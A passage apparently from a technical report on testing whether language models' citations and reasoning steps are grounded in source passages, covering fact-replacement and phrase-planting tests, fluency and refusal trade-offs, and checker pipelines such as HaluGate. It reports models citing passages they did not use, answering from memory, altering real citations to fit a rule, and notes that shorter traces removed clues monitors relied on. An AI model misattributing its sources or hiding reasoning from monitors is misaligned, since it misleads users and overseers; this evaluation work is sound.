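| Test | Procedure | Result that suggests real use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage | Delete passage A and generate the answer again | The model no longer gives 231 | Memory or another passage can supply the same number |
| Replace a fact | Change 27 women to 37 and generate again | The model gives 241 | The model may reject a number it finds implausible |
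| Plant a phrase | Copy "231 people" into a passage the model did not cite and generate again | The citation stays on passage A | The other passage now does contain the words |
| Delete a step | Cut step 1 from the trace and let the model continue | The answer changes | The model can work out the missing step again |

Models often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so two runs can differ even when the prompt is the same. The tester should either turn off this random sampling or run the unchanged prompt several times for comparison.

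### Changing 27 women to 37

If passage A gives 37 women and everything else stays the same, the total becomes 204 + 37 = 241, and 241 − 11 = 230 remain. Different outputs would suggest different explanations.

| Step 1 | Step 3 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 241 | 230 | The model used passage A and carried the result into step 3 |
| 231 | 220 | The model answered from memory or found the old number elsewhere in the prompt |
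| 241 | 220 | Step 1 followed the passage, but step 3 did not follow step 1 |
| 231 | 230 | The edit affected step 3 by a route that step 1 does not show |
| 241, with a warning that 37 looks wrong | 230 | The model used the passage and noticed the conflict with its memory |
| Some other number, or a refusal | Any | The test is inconclusive |

Step 2 should give eleven every time, because passage B stays the same. If that number changes too, the output is probably too unstable to interpret.

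The test works well here because the edit has exactly one correct consequence. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits of this kind and checks whether the answer switches to the expected new one, which is stricter than checking for any change. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) likewise uses only tasks in which the intermediate result determines the decision by a fixed rule.

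The tester also has to remove every trace of the old number. If passage A adds that 12% of participants were women, that figure has to become 15%. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the text of passages but not their titles, so a passage was still titled "2016 Summer Olympics" after the year in its text had been changed to 2029. Editing the titles too reduced the share of claims that Qwen2.5-7B seemed to make from memory, from 18.7% to 8.2%.

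In the corrected experiment, six open models answered up to 800 questions with five passages each. The researchers replaced a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, and asked again. Excluding inconclusive cases, the smallest Qwen model kept the original number least often, 1.2% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B kept it most often, 15.7% of the time. Within the Qwen family, the rate mostly rose with size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters.

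Some of this resistance is good judgement, since a model that rejects an absurd date is not necessarily ignoring the passage. The size of the edit made a large difference:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B kept the original | Qwen2.5-14B kept the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The first row is the best guide to ordinary use, where a corrected document usually differs only a little from the old one. With the middle setting, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number along with an objection in about a quarter of all cases. When given 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it repeated the date and added that the source might contain an error. Abbas and colleagues count this as following the source, and such a reply is close to ideal for a tool that answers from documents.

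Their test of support checkers is harder to interpret. Entailment classifiers distinguished claims made from memory from claims based on the passages no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.55 for the main classifier. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written, which would explain a failure on unedited documents. But in this experiment the edit had removed the original number from every passage, so a claim made from memory conflicted with the passage it cited, and a good verifier should have rejected it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that small classifiers overlook a changed number than that support checking is limited in general.

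Commercial models seem to follow documents that contradict them most of the time. In a test in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), researchers told each model that it had previously given a certain answer, then showed it a document that contradicted this answer. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time, Gemini 97.1% and Claude 94.2%. When the researchers set up the conflict differently, the rates were 84.0%, 96.0% and 85.1%, respectively. These figures concern answers, not citations, but they suggest that testing a model with only one conflict setup isn't enough.

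### Planting a phrase in an unused passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations. The model answered 1,444 real search questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a phrase the model had cited, typically about four tokens long, and added it to the end of another document. They then asked the question again and looked at cases where the new answer repeated the phrase.

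| Where they planted the phrase | Answers that repeated it | Planted document cited for it |
|---|---|---|
| A document from an unrelated search | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

In one case, researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model named Weathers and cited the Nixon passage.

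However, the model also kept citing the two original passages, which may well have been its real sources. The widely quoted 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that pointed to unused passages, though the paper presents it as a measure of unfaithful citation.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, added a check on whether the planted documents could have supplied the answer. The model reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases when given only the planted document, and in roughly 30% to 40% when given only passages it had originally cited. The gap suggests most planted documents were not sufficient sources. But the second figure is surprisingly low, which shows how much the output varies when the set of documents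 changes.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B and a stricter format that allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite a passage with a planted phrase only by dropping its original citation. In one example, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After the researchers added four words of its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, even though the Ledger article was still available. Citations switched in this way for 14.0% of claims on the same kind of search questions that Wallat and colleagues used, but for only 2.9% on RAGTruth.

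The citation format probably explains much of the drop from 57% to 14%, since Command-R+ cited three documents per statement on average and could add one without dropping another. The counting method also matters, because Khan and Bhuyan kept all answers, including those that did not repeat the phrase. Dividing the earlier experiment's 273 planted citations by all 702 of its cases would lower its rate from 57% to 39%.

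As a control, Khan and Bhuyan also inserted an unrelated passage without the planted phrase. The models cited it in only 0.2% of cases, so the phrase itself caused nearly all the changes. The control matters more for documents that the model already cites elsewhere in the answer. All of these documents were cited before planting, so finding 79% to 90% of them still cited somewhere in the answer afterward does not show that the phrase had an effect.

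In a further test, three search agents trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards based mainly on correct answers, cited no more faithfully than the original. One was three points worse on RAGTruth. The sample was too small to reliably detect an improvement of a few points, but an improvement of seven or more would probably have shown up. This fits the previous section's finding that models can get better answers without better-supported traces.

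Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of all these results. Once the phrase is in the passage, a model told to cite where the words appear could reasonably cite it. Planting a phrase shows that shared wording can attract a citation, but replacing a fact is a better test of where the answer came from.

Research on model internals suggests that citing can be partly separate from answering. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a relevant or an irrelevant document and swapped internal values between the two runs. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on matching names, such as "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. Amplifying the components involved by 20% made the model supply more than 90% of the citations it had been missing, and barely changed how often its answers were correct. The study used simple questions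 with one document each, so citing in a long reasoning trace may work differently.

### Removing passages and steps

Removing a passage is the easiest test to run but often the hardest to interpret. If the model still writes 231 without passage A, it may have used passage A the first time and memory the second. Abbas and colleagues compared removal with their own test, which replaces a number. The drop in a claim's probability after removing a single passage identified claims the model made from memory with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

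Removal is still useful for step 4 of the trial, which has no number to edit. If the model still gives side effects as the cause without passage B, the claim did not depend on that passage. If the claim disappears, passage B prompted it but still doesn't support it. A passage can also support a step without influencing it.

For systems that search several times, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from one set of search results and replays the run from that point. *Project Ariadne* (2026) similarly replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and has the agent regenerate everything after it.

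A change to a step can be scored by how much less probable it makes the original answer, as in *LIFT* (2025):

score = ln p(answer | original trace) − ln p(answer | changed trace)

If altering step 1 lowers the probability of "220" from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.02, so the step had little effect on the answer.

Low scores are common. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a study of 16 frontier models, reports that removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions. This doesn't prove that the models didn't use their written reasoning. If someone deletes "So 220 remained", the model can redo the subtraction, and in a long trace several steps may contain the same information.

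Altering a step is more informative than deleting it. Suppose a tester changes step 1 to "The trial enrolled 241 people" but leaves the figure of 27 women in passage A unchanged. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to this kind of change. The model might carry the error forward and write 230, point out the mistake and return to 220, or write 220 without comment. Only the open correction shows that the model detected the altered step, and a tester who records only final answers can't distinguish it from the uncommented 220.

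All these tests need at least one extra run, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a signal that needs less computation. The best one compares the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the documents, and had an average AUC of 0.79. It wasn't accurate enough to act on, because at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The signal mostly shows which claims the model can produce without documents, but of 220 such claims from Qwen2.5-7B, 191 still followed the edited passage.

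### What an outsider can inspect

Anyone with access to a model can edit the documents it is given and compare its answers, but editing a reasoning step requires the trace and a way to make the model continue from the edited step. Yu and colleagues describe in their survey what a checker can learn when a provider shows the full trace, a summary, or no reasoning.

| What the provider shows | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
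|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Each step against the documents, later reuse of an error, and whether the answer agrees with the trace | Whether the displayed steps determined the answer |
| Summary | The answer and the claims in the summary | Steps the summary leaves out, including where an error began |
| Answer only | The answer and any recorded actions, such as searches | Every reasoning step |

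Their survey marks each possible fault as confirmed, ruled out or unknown, and a step that nobody can see must count as unknown. Suppose the hidden trace for the trial has four steps and the summary includes only the first two, both of which have support. Two steps have then passed and two are unknown, so the share of supported steps could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Reporting it as 100% would hide step 4. The first error in a summary may also not be the first error in the trace.

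Summaries may also contain very little. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on human rights cases under three prompt settings. The provider exposed only a summary of the reasoning, which was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, even though the models averaged about 1,700 to 3,500 hidden reasoning tokens. The study therefore assessed only the final output.

Even when a full trace agrees with the answer, the agreement rules out a visible contradiction but does not show that the trace produced the answer. Yu and colleagues also cite research in which training models to write shorter traces removed clues that monitors relied on, with little loss of accuracy. A provider that changes how much reasoning a model writes may therefore change what a checker can find, even if the answers stay about as accurate.

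### Checking the answer when the reasoning is hidden

As the remainder problem showed, a checker can reject a wrong answer without seeing any reasoning. Yu and colleagues point out that a rule requiring an independent calculation before release would therefore stop such an answer whether the provider showed the full trace, a summary or only the number.

This argument is strong when the user needs one answer and the documents determine it. Whether the answer is supported then matters more than whether the model post-rationalised it, provided the verifier checks all the relevant passages and can identify the current version. Checking only the cited passage would not be enough if the model had picked an outdated one.

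The argument is weaker when a system will keep answering questions as its documents change. A correct answer of 220 today could come from the passages or from memory, and the two will differ once the passages are corrected. An outsider can test which one the system used, without seeing its reasoning, by changing 27 women to 37 in the passages and checking whether the final answer changes from 220 to 230.

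## What the checks cost in fluency, completeness and speed

A system can pass every test of support and still be a poor tool. If asked what happened to the trial's participants, it might reply only "Eleven withdrew before week 8." Passage B fully supports that answer, but the answer leaves out how many people enrolled and how many remained. Another system might give all the numbers in copied sentences that barely fit together, or take a minute to write three lines.

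A support score alone doesn't measure these costs. Suppose sources support eight of a draft's ten claims. If a checker deletes the two unsupported claims and three of the supported ones, the score rises from 80% to 100%, but the reader loses three correct facts. An evaluation therefore needs separate measures of fluency (how well the text reads), completeness (how much of the needed information the answer contains), usefulness (whether it answers the question), willingness to answer, and delay.

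### What fluency scores measure

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods that tie text to evidence, uses "fluency" to mean natural, grammatical text and "coherence" to mean a logical flow of ideas. Experiments often mix the two.

In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), native speakers rated fluency on a scale where 5 means that a proficient native speaker could have written the text, 3 that the meaning is clear but some phrasing is awkward, and 1 that the text is largely unintelligible. Automated error messages also score 1, so a system that often fails to answer would look less fluent than its prose is. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had raters look for misprints, incoherent sentences and abrupt transitions, then choose one of three levels. Neither scale measures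 whether the sources support the text, so the invented reason in step 4 would probably get top marks on both.

Ratings by a language model cost less but may miss differences. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) describes a method that writes each sentence independently, which ought to cause abrupt transitions. A language model rated the method's output 1.3 on a scale of 1 to 3 for fluency and 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 5 for coherence, the same scores as an ordinary prompt for cited answers. The method may have done no harm, but the ordinary prompt's fluency score of 1.3 left little room for a lower one.

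Researchers also measure how similar a text is to one that a person wrote. In *LAQuer* (2025), a method that chooses its evidence before writing scored higher than plain generation on three such measures (ROUGE-L, METEOR and MAUVE) and lower on a fourth, BLEURT. The evidence-first text shared more words with the human version, but the plain text was closer in meaning. These scores don't establish which text reads better, since a text can use the same words as the human version and still be clumsy.

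Perplexity needs no human text. It measures how predictable another model finds the tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of ln p(token))

Here n is the number of tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. Lower values usually count as more fluent. However, an unfamiliar drug name raises the perplexity of a good sentence. Repetition lowers perplexity, so the padding that models write under step rewards could score as very fluent.

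### An early test of fluency against support

In *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Aksitov, Chang and Shakeri (2023) tested whether tying a model to evidence makes its replies worse. They had Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, reply to 100 conversations that ended in a question. They varied the evidence, the instructions, the amount of earlier conversation and the randomness of the wording.

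As a proxy for fluency, they measured "sensibleness", or whether the reply makes sense in the conversation, which is closer to coherence than to grammar. They measured attribution with an entailment classifier that compared the reply with the evidence. It agreed with human raters 75% of the time when it used the whole passage at once and 87% when it used two sentences at a time and kept the best score.

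When the prompt included the right passage and the full conversation, larger models did better on support and fluency combined. Turning off random sampling helped about as much as moving up one model size. There isn't always a trade-off between support and fluency, because a more capable model can improve on both.

The researchers found a clear trade-off when they limited the length of the input. As they replaced earlier turns of the conversation with evidence, attribution rose and fluency fell. Supplying several passages instead of one had a similar effect, because the right passage was more likely to be included but the passages took up more space. Fluency probably fell because the model lost the context of the conversation, rather than because of the evidence itself. When the researchers did not limit the length, they mostly found no systematic trade-off. Current models accept far longer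 inputs than PaLM's roughly 2,000 word pieces, so this trade-off should matter less now.

The proposed remedy was to prompt the model in seven different ways for each question and choose among the replies. A program discarded replies with a sensibleness score below 0.5 and picked the remaining reply with the best attribution score. Choosing by attribution alone gave better-supported but less fluent replies. With both criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model reached about the same combined score as the 540-billion-parameter model without selection.

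That comparison makes the small model look better than it is, because the same automatic scores were used to choose the replies and then to grade them. Picking the best of seven also favors replies that were scored too high by chance. Generating seven replies with the small model should still take much less computation than generating one with the large model, but the model that scored sensibleness was also large. Aksitov and colleagues suggest training a small one to replace it.

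### Copying more and reading worse

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent figures on support and fluency together. The paper compares ordinary cited answers with three ways of copying more from the source. The first puts relevant source sentences in order and adds nothing. The second does the same but adds linking phrases of up to 15 words. In the third, one model writes an answer, a reviewer comments on its copying, support, relevance and fluency, and the writer revises it.

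The table gives the average support score from two classifiers (higher is better), followed by the perplexity under GPT-2 (lower is better). Each figure covers three sets of questions.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own words with citations | 60.5 / 18.8 | 77.4 / 25.2 | 81.6 / 25.4 | 74.6 / 31.3 |
| Source sentences in order | 87.7 / 47.3 | 91.4 / 29.2 | 91.7 / 34.7 | 91.0 / 40.3 |
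| Source sentences with links | 89.3 / 52.8 | 82.0 / 20.5 | 86.8 / 33.5 | 80.5 / 32.8 |
| Draft revised to copy more | 87.3 / 21.0 | 88.7 / 21.1 | 90.5 / 22.7 | 88.9 / 26.1 |

Stringing source sentences together raised support for all four models, but it also raised perplexity, meaning the text was less fluent. Revision raised support nearly as much, and its perplexity was lower than that of ordinary cited answers for every model except Mistral. These figures suggest that support can improve without making the text less fluent. Long and colleagues write that adding links made the text even less fluent than the bare sentences, but the averages show this only for Mistral.

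There are reasons to discount the result a little. Small entailment classifiers find copied text easy to approve, so the support scores favour copying. The revision loop also aims at a copying score that is hard to reach by reasoning:

copying score = 0.6 × C + min(D^0.25 / 4, 0.4)

C is the share of the answer's tokens that lie in copied fragments, and D is larger when the fragments are long. The loop stops early only at a score of 0.99. Since the second part of the score cannot exceed 0.4, C must be at least 98% to reach that. An answer such as "220 people remained" contains a number that appears in neither passage, so the loop would keep pushing the writer away from it.

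The evidence for other methods is thinner.

| Method | Evidence on support | Evidence on fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations joined into an answer (Worledge and colleagues) | More sentences with full support than in freer rewrites | Human raters scored it below paraphrases |
| Evidence chosen before writing (*LAQuer*) | Short, precise citations | Similarity measures disagreed |
| Failed sentences rewritten (Ko and colleagues) | Small gains for weak writers, losses for GPT-4o | Similarity to a reference, merged with a score for expected facts |
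| Constrained decoding (Yeginbergen and colleagues) | Large gain in matching evidence on one dataset, mixed results on another | No fluency score |
| A quotation after each claim (Zhang and colleagues) | 13% to 78% of claims fully supported | No fluency score |

Zhang and colleagues state that their answers remain complete clinical prose after a program removes the citations, because the model writes each claim as a self-contained sentence. This describes what the prompt asks for, and they measured citations, quotations and support but not whether a series of such sentences is easy or pleasant to read. Yeginbergen and colleagues report "competitive semantic similarity scores", but these compare a claim with its citation and don't measure fluency either.

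### Premises without a conclusion

Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions by joining quotations with as few words of its own as possible, then rewrite each answer with increasing freedom. Most fluency problems in the quoted answers came from quotations that did not fit the sentence around them. Of the quoted answers that missed the top fluency rating, 91% reached it after paraphrasing. Some of those low ratings were probably due to chance, so the true benefit is likely smaller.

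Paraphrasing did less for usefulness. One set of questions required combining facts, for example to work out whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer to that one identified one director as Argentine and the other as British but left out the "No". Of 153 quoted answers in this set, 40 fell short of the top rating for usefulness, and about half of those listed premises without drawing the conclusion. In the trial, this would mean quoting 204, 27 and eleven without giving 220.

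Quoted answers averaged 57 words and paraphrases 60. A version that could drop details and draw conclusions supported by the quotations averaged 33 words. For a reasoning trace, this suggests keeping quotations beside the steps, letting the model write the final answer in its own words, and then checking separately that the answer is supported.

### Saying less

The share of supported claims also depends on how many claims a model makes. Zhang and colleagues counted the sentences with checkable claims in each model's answers to the same 222 questions. In their figures after the second search for quotations, models rank differently by percentage than by number.

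| Model | Claims | Fully supported | Supported claims | Remaining claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 433 | 92.6% | 401 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 92.7% | 497 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 85.1% | 560 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 88.4% | 584 | 77 |

GPT-5.4 mini has a higher percentage than Kimi K3 but made 183 fewer supported claims. A doctor who needs one dose would probably prefer the shorter answers, while someone compiling every recommendation might accept more checking to get more facts. More claims are not necessarily better, since some may be irrelevant.

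Strict citation rules can reduce coverage, as generation-time citation did on FEVER, and can also affect whether the answer is right. In the biomedical test by Yeginbergen and colleagues, the score for yes-or-no questions was 81.8 with a prompt asking for citations and 63.9 with constrained decoding. The researchers discount the prompt's lead because the model often answered yes or no without citing anything. That is reasonable if an uncited answer is useless, but some users will want a correct answer even without a citation. But on biomedical questions that ask for a fact, constrained decoding raised word overlap with the correct answer from 42.2 to 52.3.

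### Refusing too often

A refusal makes no unsupported claims, so a system can get a high support score by refusing often. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, distinguish refusing a question that the documents answer from answering one that they don't. Suppose the documents answer 60 of 100 questions, and a system answers 40, of which 38 are answerable. Then 95% of the questions it answered were answerable, but it refused 22 others that the documents also answer.

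The refusal rate alone is not enough to judge a system, because the ideal rate depends on how many questions can be answered from the documents. In one test set, ELI5, the documents contained answers to only 207 of 1,000 questions, so the ideal refusal rate was 79%. In another, ASQA, the ideal rate was about 36%.

Completeness is also easy to misjudge. If a reference answer lists four facts and the documents contain only two, a model that follows the rule to use only the documents can score at most 50%, while one that breaks it by adding the other two from memory can score 100%. Song and colleagues therefore count only the facts that the documents contain. When they trained models to cite and refuse properly, the citation score on ASQA rose by 26.75%, while the ordinary score for expected facts fell by 3.32%. Part of that fall may have come from the models leaving out facts they had previously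 supplied from memory, as a strict source-based system should.

### Repairs, retries and waiting

Repair can damage a text even when the sources support each new sentence. If a checker deletes "Eleven withdrew before week 8", the next sentence, "So 220 remained", no longer follows from anything the reader can see. Repair can also introduce repetition, as in the repaired *Foyle's War* answer, which stated the same marriage twice. Some researchers measure preservation, the share of the draft that survives revision, but an unedited draft scores perfectly and a single misplaced sentence barely lowers the score.

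Retries add computation and the risk of worse text. If constrained decoding fails, the system by Yeginbergen and colleagues starts again up to three times, raising the randomness setting from 0.7 to as much as 2.2. Aksitov and colleagues got worse results at 0.7 than at 0, so later attempts may well read worse. On the general-knowledge questions, all the retries failed around 40% of the time, and the user got "Cannot answer using provided documents" after waiting for four attempts.

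The revision loop by Long and colleagues can run for five rounds, each with a review and a rewrite, so one answer may take 11 model calls instead of one. Rewriting only the sentences that failed the check, as Ko and colleagues did, takes less computation.

Even quick checks add up when the model has to wait for each one before continuing. If a step takes 0.5 seconds to write and 0.3 seconds to check, a 32-step trace takes 25.6 seconds instead of 16. If five steps fail and each needs one rewrite and one more check, the total rises to 29.6 seconds.

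Checking an answer also takes the reader time. Raters in the study by Worledge and colleagues took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for the freest answers. A slower system that supplies exact quotations may save time overall if someone, such as a lawyer, has to verify every sentence.

### Does a strict rule change the kind of error?

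A model that cannot follow a rule truthfully may distort facts to satisfy it. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, though most of the important papers on these topics appeared at conferences. The models had no documents or search tools, and they had to fill in every field, so they could not answer "I don't know". Each model answered once with reasoning and once with little or none.

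| Share of 250 records | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper that breaks the journal rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real paper with accurate details | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

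With reasoning, the models followed the rule far more often but also altered the citation details of more real papers. In one case, a model gave a well-known NeurIPS conference paper a false journal, volume and page range. Such an altered citation is harder to catch than an invented one, because a search for the title finds a real paper.

Invented papers also became more common, although the rise for GPT-5.2 was small enough to be chance. The overall error rate, which counts records that were invented or had wrong details, fell from 44.0% to 33.6% for GPT-5.2 and rose from 36.8% to 50.8% for Gemini. So the results don't support the title's suggestion that distortion replaces hallucination, or the idea that only the kind of error changes.

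They also don't show that strictness caused the distortion, because Niimi compared more reasoning with less under one fixed rule. A better test would add a condition in which the models could return fewer than ten articles. Still, source checking plausibly carries the same risk, since a model that must give a quotation for every step may attach passage B to the invented side effects. Niimi recommends explicitly allowing "I don't know", and a citation format can do the same with a label for steps that have no source.

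### How to make a fair comparison

A builder who wants to know what step checks cost can compare them with a simpler system as follows:

1. Give both systems the same questions and passages, and include some questions that the passages do not answer.
2. Remove the citation markers and have one judge rate fluency and coherence. Have a different judge check support against the passages. Neither judge should have trained the system or selected its answers.
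3. Show all answers to the raters in the same way. Aksitov and colleagues found that people's ratings shifted systematically when they judged two replies to the same conversation one after the other.
4. Report the length of the answers, the number of supported claims per question, and both kinds of refusal mistake. Compare fluency on the questions that both systems answered.
5. Record the total number of tokens, including those of the verifier and any discarded drafts, along with the typical wait and the slowest 5% of waits.
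6. Give the simpler system the same amount of computation.

A fair comparison gives both systems the same number of tokens, which is easy to overlook. If a checked answer uses 4,000 tokens and an unchecked one uses 1,000, the unchecked system should get to write about three answers and use the remaining tokens to have the same verifier choose the best. Otherwise a gain from extra attempts can be mistaken for a gain from checking each step, as may have happened when tree search beat best-of-20.

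## Running the checks in a working product and auditing it

Running a strong verifier on every sentence would often keep people waiting for checks they don't need. A request for a poem, unlike a question about the trial, has no source to check against. A product can run quick checks on everything and use slower ones only for doubtful claims. The company running the product also has to audit it, because error rates from a research test may not hold for the company's own documents and users.

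### From a request to an action

A typical pipeline has four stages:

1. A small classifier decides whether the request calls for facts. If it doesn't, the answer goes out without a check.
2. A fast detector or probe reads the answer and marks doubtful claims.
3. A stronger verifier compares each marked claim with the source passages.
4. A fixed rule turns the verdict into an action, which can be to release the text, repair it, flag it or withhold it.

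Yu and colleagues point out that the rule needs more than a detector's score. They also compare what a system does with a policy fixed in advance, so a system can fail even when its answer is right. For example, if the policy requires a program to repeat every calculation, a system that releases the answer 220 without that check violates the policy.

The order of the stages matters too. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the model first answers from memory, then splits the answer into claims and rates how reliable they are. If the rating reaches a threshold, such as 70, the system returns the answer without searching. Otherwise it searches trusted archives for the subject, then the open web if those fail, and discards irrelevant documents. It writes a new answer from the remaining documents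 and checks each claim against them. If both searches fail, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

On 650 questions, a judge model usually preferred the pipeline's answers to direct answers from the same kind of model, in up to 83.7% of cases on one dataset. But the direct answers were produced without search results, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of searching. The pipeline also tended to accept false premises in questions. Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether a question can be answered before searching for evidence.

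Skipping the search when the model's confidence is high saves time on general-knowledge questions. It is a poor choice when the user supplies the documents, because a model with high confidence in an outdated figure would never retrieve the corrected one.

### HaluGate

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a complete pipeline called HaluGate. vLLM is open-source software for running language models, and HaluGate works inside a router that passes requests to a model and returns the answers. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A database tool returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model writes 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate treats the tool's output as the source text and compares the answer with it.

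A classifier first decides whether the request needs a fact check. If it does and the request includes tool results, a detector scores each token of the answer and joins neighbouring suspicious tokens into spans, here "1950" and "500 meters". An entailment classifier then compares each span with the tool results and labels it as contradicted (severity 4), neither supported nor contradicted (2), or supported (0). HaluGate drops the supported spans as false alarms.

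All three models are small enough to run on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. The table shows the delay each part adds.

| Part | Median delay | Delay in the slowest 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extracting the tool results | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Token detector | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Entailment classifier | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

By comparison, vLLM reports that a GPT-4 judge takes two to five seconds. But the table probably describes short sources, because vLLM also reports that the detector takes about 125 ms with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 ms with 16,000. A long contract would therefore take more than the 162 ms in the last row.

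The request classifier takes 12 ms and was right 96.4% of the time on vLLM's validation data. vLLM reports that it improves efficiency by 72.2% when about 35% of requests are not factual. It is unclear how this figure was reached, since skipping those requests should save about 35% of the detection work if requests are similar in length.

HaluGate checks a finished answer, but its speed suggests a similar check could run after every step. With short sources, the detector and the entailment classifier together take about 63 ms per step, or two seconds for a 32-step trace. With 4,000 tokens of source text, the detector alone would add four seconds. That delay would be acceptable in many products, so accuracy is the bigger obstacle.

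On its own, the detector has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment classifier can remove wrong flags, but it can't recover hallucinations that the detector missed, so the whole system also misses nearly half. vLLM reports no accuracy figure for the two stages together. In its tests, a single model that both finds errors and sorts them by type scored only 21.7%.

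The trial shows another weakness. The detector might mark both "because of side effects" and the correct number in "220 remained". The entailment classifier may then give both a severity of 2 unless a program repeats the calculation.

When HaluGate detects a problem, the operator can have it put a warning in the response's headers (data that other programs can read but users normally don't see), add a warning to the text, block the answer or just log it. A hospital might block contradictions and send unsupported claims to a person, while an internal search tool might only underline both. If a factual question comes with no tool results, HaluGate labels the answer as unverified. Many simpler systems would benefit from doing the same, because users may otherwise assume that an answer without a warning has passed a check.

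### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. As in the calculation for repairs, let e be the share of details that are wrong, and let c and f be the shares of wrong and good details that the checker flags. Then

share of flags that are right = (e × c) / (e × c + (1 − e) × f)

Suppose a product writes 1,000 names, dates and numbers, and 5% of them are fabricated. If its checker has the error rates that Obeso and colleagues measured for Claude's web-based labels, it will catch about 40 of the 50 fabricated details (c = 80.6%) but also flag about 150 of the 950 genuine ones (f = 15.8%), so only about one flag in five will be right.

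A second check of everything the first one flagged would remove many false alarms. In the table, the second check is assumed to have the same error rates as the first and to make its mistakes independently.

| Fabricated details per 1,000 | Checks | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One | 40 | 150 | 21% |
| 50 | Two | 32 | 24 | 58% |
| 200 | One | 161 | 126 | 56% |
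| 200 | Two | 130 | 20 | 87% |

With one check, half of the flags are right when the error rate is f/(c + f), or about 16%. At lower error rates, most flags are wrong. A checker can therefore seem to get worse when a company switches to a better model, because there are fewer errors to find. HaluGate's figure of one wrong flag in three also depends on how common hallucinations were in the test data.

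The single check is useful despite its false alarms. At the 5% error rate, it leaves 810 details unflagged, and only ten of them are fabricated, which is an error rate of 1.2%. With two checks, the rate in the unflagged text would be about 1.9%, because the second check clears some of the fabrications that the first one caught. A builder can use both results by letting a single flag trigger something harmless, such as another search, and deleting text or calling in a person only when both checks flag a detail.

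Real checkers don't make independent mistakes, and the comparison of Jev and GPT-6 Astra showed that two judges can share many of their errors. When they do, the second check removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests. The only reliable way to know how much it helps is to measure it on the product's own text.

### Tracing a claim through several stages

Some systems rewrite their material many times before anyone reads it. A program may summarise each chapter of a book, then summarise groups of summaries until only one is left. An agent may take notes on a tool's output and later reason from the notes. A claim in the final text can then agree with the summary or notes it came from, even though the original source never supported it.

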